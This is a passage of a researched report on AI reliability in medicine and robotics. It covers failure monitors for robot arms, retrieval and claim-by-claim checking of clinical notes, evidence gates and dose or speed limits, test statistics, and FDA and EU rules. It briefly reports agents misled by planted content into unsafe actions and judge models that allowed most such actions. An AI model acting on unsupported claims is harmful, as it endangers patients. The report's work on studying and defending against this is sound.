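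Lyu and colleagues tested the monitor on a physical robot arm by putting an object out of reach, so that the arm would strain towards it. Without the monitor, the arm's built-in safety system stopped it in all 20 trials. With the monitor, the safety system stopped it in four of 20 trials, and the monitor paused the arm first in the other 16. The arm could not succeed in any trial, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

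SentryVLA can also prevent some failures by sampling ten possible movements, predicting how far each departs from what a human demonstrator would do, and using the one predicted to be closest. This raised the success rate in simulation from 56% to 73%, but increased the time for each decision from 121 to 231 milliseconds.

VLA-FAIL, a monitor by Seligmann and colleagues, adds a check on whether the robot's successive plans agree. The model plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. For example, if the old plan puts the gripper 30 centimetres from the wall at a given moment and the new plan puts it 22 centimetres away, they disagree by 8 centimetres. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if such disagreement persists or if the model's internal state is unusual. It adds 1% to 2% to the computing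 time.

Results on physical robots varied widely. With the X-VLA model, VLA-FAIL caught every failure on a kitchen task and raised false alarms on 14% of successes. With π0.5, it caught 33% of failures on a mixer task with no false alarms, and 69% on a drawer task with false alarms on 33% of successes. Some of these rates are based on very few successful runs. VLA-FAIL can also miss a robot that confidently stops or doesn't follow its instructions, because its plans and internal state may look normal. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone around people.

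Podolinsky and colleagues trained their monitor only on the part of each failed run before things went wrong, so that its alarms would come early enough to prevent a failure. They scored it by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. On the physical arm, it scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on new ones, while the better version of SAFE scored 44.5% and 25.1%. On new physical tasks, both monitors did only slightly better than raising alarms at random at the start of runs, which would score 20%. In simulation, Podolinsky's monitor scored 39% on tasks that required an entirely new skill, and SAFE scored 30%.

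### What false alarms cost

As with the automated judge at Duke, most alarms can be false when real errors are rare. Test robots fail far more often than any robot a factory would buy, so a monitor's alarms are less trustworthy in use than in a test. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

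The table applies this to a monitor that catches 60% of failures, as SentryVLA did in simulation. The middle column uses SentryVLA's false-alarm rate, and the last column uses a higher one.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms, 0.9% false-alarm rate | Real alarms, 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (as in the simulation) | 98% | 82% |
| 5% | 78% | 24% |
| 1% | 41% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.6% |

Podolinsky and colleagues' calibration guarantees that at least 58% to 71% of alarms are real, depending on the target. But 58% of all their simulated runs failed, so the lower guarantee is about the same as the accuracy of raising an alarm on every run.

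Checking flagged outputs takes clinicians' time and attention. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 AI-drafted notes a day and 20 contain a serious error. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would raise 114 flags, 98 of them false. At two minutes each, staff would spend almost four hours a day checking flags to find 16 errors. They might also start to dismiss flags without reading them, including the correct ones. Raising the threshold for flagging a note would save time but let more errors through, so the hospital has to decide how many checks it will accept to prevent one error.

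A robot operator also has to choose how many false alarms to accept. Each one stops the work until somebody checks the robot, and an operator tired of the interruptions may turn the monitor off. But Park and colleagues also found that allowing more false alarms made detection earlier, so an operator who allows few may get warnings too late to use.

### When stopping is not safe

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something safe to do next. Before an arm has touched anything, stopping is usually right. If the arm is holding a heavy box, cutting the power may open the gripper and drop the box. Freezing with the gripper closed keeps hold of the box but leaves it hanging, perhaps over a person. If the gripper has closed on someone's hand, freezing keeps the hand trapped. A humanoid that locks its joints mid-step may fall over.

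Designers therefore need a separate response to an alarm for each stage of a task. A robot holding a load might lower it onto the nearest clear surface before it stops. A simpler program with its own sensors would have to control that movement, because the model whose output triggered the alarm is a poor choice for it.

Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object, so that the robot can stop, try again or hand over to a person. In their demonstrations, the robot paused, another controller moved the gripper towards the target, and the task then succeeded. They showed only individual examples and did not measure how often such corrections work. On new tasks with the physical arm, the monitor's first prediction of the failure type was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common type.

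None of these monitors can prevent harm that happens before it can react. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor checks the robot once per decision, which is every 400 milliseconds in one of their simulated set-ups. A gripper moving at half a metre a second travels 20 centimetres in that time. Robots therefore still need force limits and emergency stops, which work much closer to the motors.

Withholding a clinical output can also do harm. If a detector blocks an order for an urgent drug, the patient may get the drug late. If a health chatbot declines to answer someone having a severe asthma attack, it should at least tell them to seek emergency care.

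## Trials of methods that ground, check or restrict outputs

Detectors only select which outputs to hold back. Other methods give the model better source material, remove unsupported claims from its output, or limit what that output can do. In one hospital study, supplying the right reference text cut hallucinations by three-quarters. But each method misses certain errors, and several can miss a normal dose of the wrong drug.

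### Looking up the answer first

Retrieval gives a model text to answer from, so that it relies less on what it learned in training. A typical system splits guidelines, papers or patient records into short passages and converts each into a vector. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's vector and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers, usually with citations.

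The search may find the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one or add something that isn't in it. A citation may not support the claim it follows, as when Claude Opus 5's quotation about aspirin in pregnancy left out the timing.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured these failures separately in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. Eighteen medical experts examined answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to 200 questions, with and without retrieval. The retrieval software searched research papers, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, and gave the models 16 passages per question.

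- **Search:** Only 22% of the passages supported any essential part of the correct answer. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did.
- **Use:** GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received. Its average answer cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones.
- **Citation:** About 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's were not among the retrieved passages. The researchers could not verify 13% of these extra references from GPT-4o and 77% of those from Llama.

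The share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62% with retrieval, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Those differences amount to 12 and 2 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm. Its relevance figures may also understate how many retrieved passages were relevant, because a passage that supported only an optional detail counted as irrelevant.

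Better retrieval helped Llama, the weaker model, most. The researchers added a filter for irrelevant passages and used the model's first answer to search again. With these changes, Llama's best score on one set of exam questions was 64.8%, compared with 52.8% without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 percentage points on the two hardest sets and did not improve on the other three.

### When the right text is easy to find

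Retrieval works much better when the source contains the answer and the software can reliably find it. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions written from a German surgical guideline. When the models could search that guideline, their hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4%, as scored by an automated judge.

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B, an open model, on a Chinese teaching hospital's own server to look for problems in 213 prescriptions. The software used each drug's code, rather than a similarity search, to look up its package insert (the official leaflet on doses, uses and interactions) and put the relevant text into the prompt. If it found no match, it flagged the drug for the pharmacist to check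 by hand.

Senior pharmacists looked for statements that contradicted the inserts or established clinical guidance. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and on 10 (4.7%) with them. Nine of those 10 also had hallucinations when the model didn't have the inserts.

Better retrieval would not have prevented the ten remaining errors, because the correct inserts were in the prompt every time. Eight involved interactions between drugs, mostly on prescriptions with more than two drugs, where the model had to combine several inserts. The true error rate may be higher, since the pharmacists checked only the problems the model reported, not its reasons for approving a prescription.

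The system still helped the two junior pharmacists who tested it. They missed 28 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions without it and one with it, but they accepted 5 of its 15 false alarms. None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant drug interaction, so the study can't show whether the system would catch one.

A system that rarely hallucinates on single questions may do so more often later in a conversation. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, sent the same query to a clinical retrieval system 100 times. The system hallucinated in 5% of runs when the query came first and in 40% when it followed ten earlier exchanges. A hospital that tests only opening questions could badly underestimate the error rate its staff will encounter.

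Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on relevant material, can also add knowledge. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (2026) compared it with retrieval. The average hallucination score fell from 2.3 to 1.4 with retrieval, 1.3 with fine-tuning and 1.2 with both, and the three systems did not differ significantly from one another. Retrieval is easier to update when guidance changes, because the hospital can replace a document without retraining the model.

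### Checking a note claim by claim

Fact-checking software can compare a finished draft with the patient's record to look for errors, such as a discharge summary that says the patient went home on apixaban, a blood thinner, when nobody prescribed it.

1. The software splits the summary into single claims. One of them is "apixaban, prescribed, 5 mg twice daily, at discharge".
2. It searches the record for the closest entry and finds "metoprolol, prescribed, 50 mg twice daily, at discharge". Metoprolol is a heart drug.
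3. It compares the two. The drugs differ and nothing else in the record mentions apixaban, so the claim has no support.
4. It deletes the claim or flags it for a clinician.

Deleting an unsupported statement is quicker than flagging it, but it can cause an omission, because the doctor may have prescribed apixaban a few minutes earlier, before the record was updated. Flagging takes more time but lets the doctor decide. Comparing the statement with the record is also harder if the record contains "consider apixaban", because the closest entry names the right drug and the software has to distinguish a drug under consideration from one that the patient received. The summaries of heart-attack transfers sometimes contained this error.

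In December 2025, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues tested a checker that splits each claim into item, attribute, value and time, described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*. A small language-processing model finds the closest entry in the record, and fixed rules then check for conflicts in negation, numbers and the order of events, for states that can't occur together, and for missing facts, including treatments that a diagnosis implies. Because the check uses no generative model, the same claim and record always produce the same verdict, and a clinician can see which rule a claim broke.

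The researchers report a precision of 89% and a recall of 82%, but these figures describe how well the checker recognises supported claims. For safety, it matters more how many unsupported claims it catches. The published rates correspond to these counts for 3,786 claims from 104 summaries:

| | Record supports the claim | Record does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passes it | 2,340 | 288 |
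| Checker flags it | 502 | 656 |

The checker caught 656 of 944 unsupported claims, or 69.5%. An average summary would still contain nearly three unsupported claims that the checker missed, along with about 11 flags, five of them false alarms. The checker does not suggest corrections, so a clinician would have to resolve every flag.

Some of the unsupported claims may have been trivial. The summaries averaged nine each, yet the two clinician reviewers scored 97 of the 104 summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

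### When the detector is also the judge

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a patient's record supports each sentence of a discharge summary. The system turns the record into a network of linked facts, so that it can connect a drug with a diagnosis or test result stored elsewhere. It then retrieves the facts related to each sentence and assigns one of four grades: strong support, weak support, no support or contradiction.

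A separate model planted errors in the summaries of 50 test patients. A version of Qwen3-14B trained for this task caught 90.9% of the contradictions, compared with 43.0% without that training. Of the trained model's contradiction alerts, 76.5% were correct. These results may overstate the system's performance because the planted errors came from the same process that produced the training examples. A manual check of a sample confirmed about 97% of the automatic labels.

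The system was much worse at identifying particular types of error. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.594 for medication errors and 0.111 for invented facts. An invented operation is harder to identify than a changed dose because the record contains nothing that directly contradicts it.

Ye and colleagues then ran the detector on 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, a medical model. The detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) and labelled 38 of those 45 as invented facts, the type it had identified least accurately in the main test. No physician checked these flags, so this test does not establish how often Meditron hallucinated. In a separate example, the detector flagged a true statement that a patient had received intravenous fluids, because the record only implied the treatment.

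A model can also check its own answer. In *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions about discharge notes, looked for the most serious error in each answer, rewrote the answer if they found one, and selected which version to keep. This significantly improved accuracy for three of five models, as scored by GPT-4o against clinician-verified reference answers. But a model that invents a drug with high confidence may approve it again during the check.

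### Comparing words with and without the image

Contrastive decoding applies a similar check to images while the model is still writing. It addresses the problem behind many mirages, which is that the words in a question can suggest an answer without the scan. The software calculates each possible next word's probability twice, once with the image and once with the image blanked out or degraded. The difference measures how much the image supports the word $w$:

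$$\Delta(w) = \ln p(w \mid \text{text, image}) - \ln p(w \mid \text{text only})$$

Suppose a model is describing a chest X-ray and is choosing between "effusion" (fluid around the lung) and "fracture".

| Next word | Probability with image | Probability without image | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| effusion | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| fracture | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.61 |

Greedy decoding would pick "effusion", although the image barely affected its probability. A simple contrastive method might subtract 0.5 from the log probability of any word with a $\Delta$ below 0.2. "Effusion" would then score −1.70 and "fracture" −1.39, so the model would write "fracture".

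This adjustment can also penalise a correct word. If the question already makes an effusion likely, the word "effusion" will have a low $\Delta$ even when the scan shows one.

In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (September 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested a version called SAFE on three older 7-billion-parameter models. SAFE averages $\Delta$ over the last few tokens and penalises low scores, most strongly near the start of an answer. The tests used general benchmarks, not medical ones.

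With the model LLaVA-1.5, SAFE reduced the hallucination rate on one benchmark to 44%, while the other methods had rates of 74% to 83%. That benchmark has only 96 questions, and a single GPT model judged the answers. On image captions the gain was small:

| LLaVA-1.5 captions | Standard method (beam search) | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that mention an absent object | 56.2% | 53.0% |
| Real objects mentioned | 76.4% | 74.6% |
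| Average length in words | 102.6 | 95.3 |
| Hallucinated tokens per 100 | 16.2 | 16.0 |

SAFE's captions were shorter and mentioned fewer of the objects present. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the rate of hallucinated tokens hardly differed, so much of the improvement may come from shorter captions. In a radiology report, a detail omitted this way could be a small fracture. On college-level science questions, SAFE scored 23%, compared with 28% to 32% for the two standard methods, which suggests it can also interfere with knowledge that doesn't come from the image.

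SAFE takes about twice as much computing as comparable methods. Zhao and colleagues warn that it may suppress useful details and that their results do not justify using it for medical diagnosis.

### From an unsupported claim to an action

An AI agent's false claim is most dangerous when it leads to an action. An agent might order magnesium because it wrongly believes that a patient's level is low. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, measure how often this happens:

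$$\text{conversion rate} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims that led to an unsafe action}}{\text{unsupported claims on which an action depended}}$$

An action depends on a claim if changing the claim would change whether the software should allow the action. A claim about the magnesium level meets this test, but one about the patient's hair colour does not. The measure therefore complements the hallucination rate. If 2% of an agent's proposed orders depended on an unsupported claim, and half of those claims led to an unsafe order, 1% of its proposed orders would be unsafe for this reason.

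The trial used 500 browser, email and document tasks, many with deliberately misleading content. The tasks involved 1,103 unsupported claims that an action depended on.

| Protection | Claims that led to an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 1,103 (100%) |
| Warning in the prompt | 547 (49.6%) |
| Evidence gate | 0 |

The evidence gate is a fixed program that lists the facts that must be true before each type of action. Separate software must confirm those facts, and the model's own statements do not count as evidence. In the magnesium example, a gate would read the latest magnesium result from the laboratory database and block the order if the level was normal. If the evidence was incomplete, the gate could prompt a person for input.

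The warning's partial effect resembles the result of the Mount Sinai experiment with planted details. Using a second model as a judge worked even less well. In one test, GPT-5.4 as the judge allowed 99% of unsafe actions, and the best of four more elaborate versions allowed 79%. These rates come from tasks designed to mislead, so they don't predict how often an ordinary hospital agent would act on a false claim.

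The gate's perfect score follows largely from its design, because the model's claims don't affect its decisions. It can still fail if the separate software misreads the evidence or if its designers leave a condition off the list. When GPT-5.4 drafted lists for 12 additional tools, its first attempt included 46% of the conditions that experts had specified. A gate can also block legitimate work; in a smaller browser test, the agent completed 85.7% of legitimate tasks. The researchers did not test robots or clinical orders.

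### Limits on orders and movements

Simpler limits restrict actions without checking why the model proposed them. Ordering software can reject any dose above a fixed maximum. A hospital can also give an agent a short list of permitted orders that includes routine blood tests but not opioid prescriptions.

A dose limit can be wrong if the data it uses is wrong. For example, if the maximum single dose of a children's painkiller is 15 milligrams per kilogram, the limit for a child who weighs 20 kilograms (44 pounds) is 300 milligrams. If someone enters the weight as 44 kilograms, the software will allow 660 milligrams. A limit also can't catch an order that the agent fails to place, which was a common failure in the MedAgentBench experiment.

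Robots can have similar limits in a separate controller that the foundation model can't override. A speed cap shortens the distance an arm travels before it stops. For a speed $v$, a reaction time $t$ and a braking deceleration $b$, that distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

An arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 20 centimetres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. At 0.25 metres per second, it needs about 3 centimetres. If the arm still makes contact, a force cap can reduce the harm.

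A collision limit can reduce the speed gradually as the arm approaches an obstacle. One common rule is

$$v_{\text{max}} = k\,(d - d_{\text{min}})$$

where $d$ is now the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\text{min}}$ is the smallest distance allowed, and $k$ controls how sharply the arm slows down. If $k$ is 2 per second and $d_{\text{min}}$ is 5 centimetres, an arm 15 centimetres away may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second. If the model commands 50, the controller reduces it to 20. At 5 centimetres, the arm can't get any closer.

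The controller needs an accurate distance, so it may fail to protect a glass that its sensors can't see. It also has to let the gripper touch the object the robot is meant to pick up. If the foundation model chooses that object and chooses wrongly, the limit no longer protects the wrong object from contact. A robot that mistakes bleach for water could then pick up the bleach without breaking any rule.

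The robot arm in Lyu and colleagues' physical trials had a built-in safety stop, but its task was impossible, so the trials can't show how often such a stop would interrupt a task that could have succeeded. A fair test of a safety layer has to measure both violations and completed tasks, because a robot can avoid collisions simply by not moving.

### What each method leaves behind

The methods act at different points, so an error that one of them misses may be easy for another to stop.

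| Method | An error it can stop | An error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A dose misremembered from training | A wrong conclusion from the correct leaflet |
| Claim-by-claim checking | A drug that appears nowhere in the record | A false allergy already in the record |
| Contrastive decoding | A finding suggested only by the question | A real shadow mistaken for a tumour |
| Evidence gate | An order based on an invented test result | An order based on a real result from a mislabelled sample |
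| Dose limit | A tenfold overdose | A normal dose of a plausible but wrong drug |
| List of permitted orders | A prescription the agent has no authority to write | An unnecessary test of a permitted type |
| Speed and force limits | A hard blow or a crushing grip | A gentle delivery of the wrong medicine |
| Collision limit | An arm hitting a shelf | A smooth grasp of the wrong cup |

Combining methods helps most when they rely on different information. If retrieval left an error in 5% of notes and a checker missed 30% of those errors, 1.5% of notes would still contain one. This assumes the checker catches the errors retrieval leaves as often as it catches others. If retrieval and the checker use the same patient record, a false penicillin allergy in that record will pass through both. Asking the patient could reveal the mistake, because the answer doesn't come from the record.

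## How much testing is enough, and what regulators ask for

A system with several of these safeguards will still make some errors, so a hospital or factory needs to know how rare they are. Testing can show that the error rate is probably below a certain limit, but showing that it is very low requires many different cases. Three hundred cases without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1%. The FDA has not yet decided how many cases a developer should test for a device that uses generative AI, its term for models that produce new text, images or other content. Many products that doctors and patients already use fall outside its rules.

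### How small error rates add up

If each step of a job has a probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Asgari and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence. At that rate, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination. A robot that succeeds at 96% of tasks, like the one that packed car parts, would complete 50 in a row only 13% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at 99.9% of tasks.

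Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose the robot fails only in one shift out of 25, when low sun dazzles its camera and it fails all 50 of its tasks. Its overall success rate is still 96%, but 96% of its shifts are now free of failures, compared with 13% if failures were independent. Testers should therefore record when and where each failure happened, as well as how many there were.

### What a test without failures proves

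Suppose a system passes all $n$ independent trials. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce a perfect score 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. The true rate could be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Each failure during the test raises the number of trials required to establish the same bound.

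| Failures in the test | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 770 | about 7,800 |

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A developer with such a system should plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

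The developer must choose the test size in advance and report every attempt. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing any one 300-trial test without a failure, but about an even chance of doing so at least once in 14 tests.

### More cases or more repeats

Running one patient's case 300 times without a failure shows that the model rarely fails on that case. It gives almost no information about other patients, because a model that is right every time about one patient can be wrong every time about another.

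The value of repeats depends on how similar the results are within each case. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two runs of the same case. It is 0 if one result doesn't help to predict the other, and 1 if they always match. For estimating the average failure rate, $m$ cases with $k$ runs each are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

separate cases with one run each. Here is what 300 runs are worth when a tester divides them in different ways:

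| Design | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, 1 run each | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 60 cases, 5 runs each | 167 | 100 | 65 |
| 30 cases, 10 runs each | 107 | 55 | 33 |
| 1 case, 300 runs | 5 | 2 | 1 |

New cases are always better if they cost no more than repeats. But a clinician may need half an hour to prepare a case and only three minutes to grade another output from it. The most efficient number of runs per case is then

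$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a new case}}{\text{cost of a run}} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With a cost ratio of 10, this gives about six runs per case if $\rho$ is 0.2, three if it is 0.5 and one if it is 0.9. $\rho$ can't be estimated from a test with no failures, so a cautious tester would use the number of cases rather than runs in the rule of three.

Measuring variability still requires repeated runs. One sensible design runs most cases once and a smaller set of high-risk cases many times. Thirty runs of a case would have a 96% chance of revealing a wrong answer that the model gives 10% of the time.

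### One success in five, or five out of five

Developers sometimes report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. A patient usually gets only one output, and a hospital needs it to be right every time. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$.

| Success rate per run | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
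|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 96% | over 99.99% | 82% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 95% |

The first measure suits tasks where a reliable check can pick out a good attempt. It also describes what a vendor could gain by generating five notes and submitting the best one. Ontario's offline test of AI scribes did not rule this out.

The average success rate alone doesn't determine either measure. Suppose system A succeeds on 80% of runs for every case, while system B always succeeds on 80% of cases and always fails on the rest. If each case is run five times, A succeeds on all five runs for about 33% of cases and B for 80%. B is more predictable, but rerunning it on a case it fails will never produce a success.

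Testers therefore have to calculate the all-runs measure for each case and average the results. If eight of ten runs of a case succeeded, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no failure, which gives an estimate of 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method overestimates on average.

### A test protocol

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends many of the precautions below. The steps for robots, the number of repeats and the altered inputs follow from the experiments and calculations above.

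1. Fix the model version, prompt, settings and software, and test the finished product as people will use it. A test at temperature 0 would understate the variation in a product that runs at 0.7. For a robot, also fix the camera, gripper and controller.
2. Before the first run, define a failure, the severity grades and the pass mark.
3. Take consecutive real cases, so that nobody can leave out the ambiguous ones. Use unpublished records from several sites, and remove information that came later. McKinney and colleagues warn that a sepsis test should not reveal that doctors had already given antibiotics. Test rare, dangerous cases as a separate set.
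4. Start each case in a fresh session and repeat the high-risk cases about 30 times. If users will have long conversations with the product, test those too.
5. Reword the inputs, remove some of them and supply wrong ones, such as another patient's scan or an instruction that names an absent object. Count needless refusals as well as invented answers.
6. Have people grade the outputs without knowing which system produced them. If a language model does the grading, check a sample by hand.
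7. Run the product alongside normal work without letting its output affect patients. Run a robot at low speed, away from people.
8. Repeat a fixed set of tests after every change to the model, prompt or hardware, and keep checking samples once the product is in use.

Retesting is necessary even if the supplier changes nothing. *Risks in large language models*, from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), points out that performance can decline when the patients or the medical guidelines change.

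Weighting errors by severity can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a minor error counts 1 point and a life-threatening one 100. A system with 12 minor errors in 300 notes scores 12 points, while one with two minor errors and one life-threatening error scores 102, although it made a quarter as many errors. However, a developer can still offset a life-threatening error in the weighted total by removing enough minor ones, so the most serious errors need a separate limit.

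### What the FDA has proposed

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change in policy, so developers still work under the general rules for medical devices. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

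The FDA acknowledges that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing of a representative sample, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency is considering a "competency-based" approach instead, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A developer would first run benchmarks on the finished product and then confirm its performance in realistic clinical conditions.

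Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the plan in detail. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review. The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The ten proposed benchmark elements include:

- consistency across repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of the input and long conversations
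- calibration, with false confidence counted as a safety failure
- staying within the approved purpose, with excessive refusal also counted as a failure

Clinical confirmation could range from tests on old patient records to a prospective trial, though the FDA would not require such a trial for every device. After an update, the developer could repeat the original benchmarks.

The discussion paper covers hallucination, variability and model updates, but only as topics for future rules. Shyr and colleagues note that an earlier draft guidance, from January 2025, already recommends measuring repeatability and reproducibility. That guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when the head of the FDA's device centre said the centre planned to finalise it, according to MedTech Dive.

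The FDA's advisers have discussed generative AI twice. The first meeting, recorded in the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), covered testing before sale, risk management and monitoring after sale. The FDA's briefing paper for that meeting said that existing quantitative methods may be insufficient and that manufacturers should consider whether generative AI suits the intended use, according to a summary by Helsedirektoratet. The second meeting, in November 2025, concerned mental health devices. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), its chair said it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. Experts there still raised concerns about people using unregulated chatbots for mental health support.

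### Products outside the FDA's rules

The FDA regulates AI models only when they count as medical devices. It doesn't currently review general-purpose chatbots, and Innolitics reports that it may not review AI scribes either. Some software that advises clinicians is also exempt. One condition for that exemption is that the software does not analyse medical images, which excludes models that read scans, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

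Even the number of generative AI products the FDA has authorised is unclear. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Yet the record for *K253281 UpDoc* shows the FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin-dosing product, in December 2025. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes it as a language model that talks to patients and passes structured facts to a protocol set by the clinician. The FDA classified it as a drug dose calculator, which may explain the discrepancy.

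### British and European rules, and robot standards

Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, products that use generative AI to summarise are likely to be medical devices. The UK regulator does not class software that only transcribes as a medical device.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. The AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. This requirement does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. It was originally due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

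The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour to keep a machine within its defined task and space. That wording may not cover a model that stops learning before sale. Neither this regulation nor the one on medical devices mentions hallucination.

Industrial robots also have a safety standard, ISO 10218, which focuses on safety functions such as protective stops. The 2011 edition normally required these functions to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Nobody could show this for a foundation model by testing alone, because the rule of three would require 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of simple components, which is a good reason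 to keep the safety stop separate from the model.

### Certifying a general-purpose model for one use

Supporters of certification for a single use argue that regulators can judge a finished product without judging everything its model could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and objects to broad claims of "competency". UpDoc is a good example because it has one purpose and a fixed protocol determines the dose.

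Critics doubt that labelling a general model for a narrow use will limit it to that use. Eglovitch reports that the FDA cites two studies which found generative AI too broad, changeable and opaque for the current device rules. A conversation can also drift from general information to advice about a particular drug. The supplier of the underlying model may update it without the device maker's involvement.

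The FDA has suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. But Innolitics notes that such a file would not authorise a model for any use, and the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose.

Certification for one use is reasonable if other software restricts what the model can do and the supplier keeps the version fixed. Without those conditions, the product in use a month later may differ from the one the regulator tested.

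The two sides also disagree about who should do the testing. Provider groups argue that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A developer can run large general tests more cheaply than a hospital, but only the hospital can test the product on its own patients and records.

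### Testing before sale or monitoring afterwards

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a test before sale measures one version at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has allowed for such exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them, and that it has not explained how developers should derive acceptance criteria for outputs that vary.

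Monitoring is also limited by sample size. Suppose a hospital checks 50 notes a week and the rate of serious errors rises from 0.5% to 2%. Over four weeks, reviewers would expect to find four errors instead of one. An alarm set at four errors would rarely sound if the rate had not changed, but it would miss this increase about 43% of the time. Meanwhile, the unchecked notes would reach patients. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing where one error can kill, but a better one where staff can correct errors later.

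### Zero error or current practice

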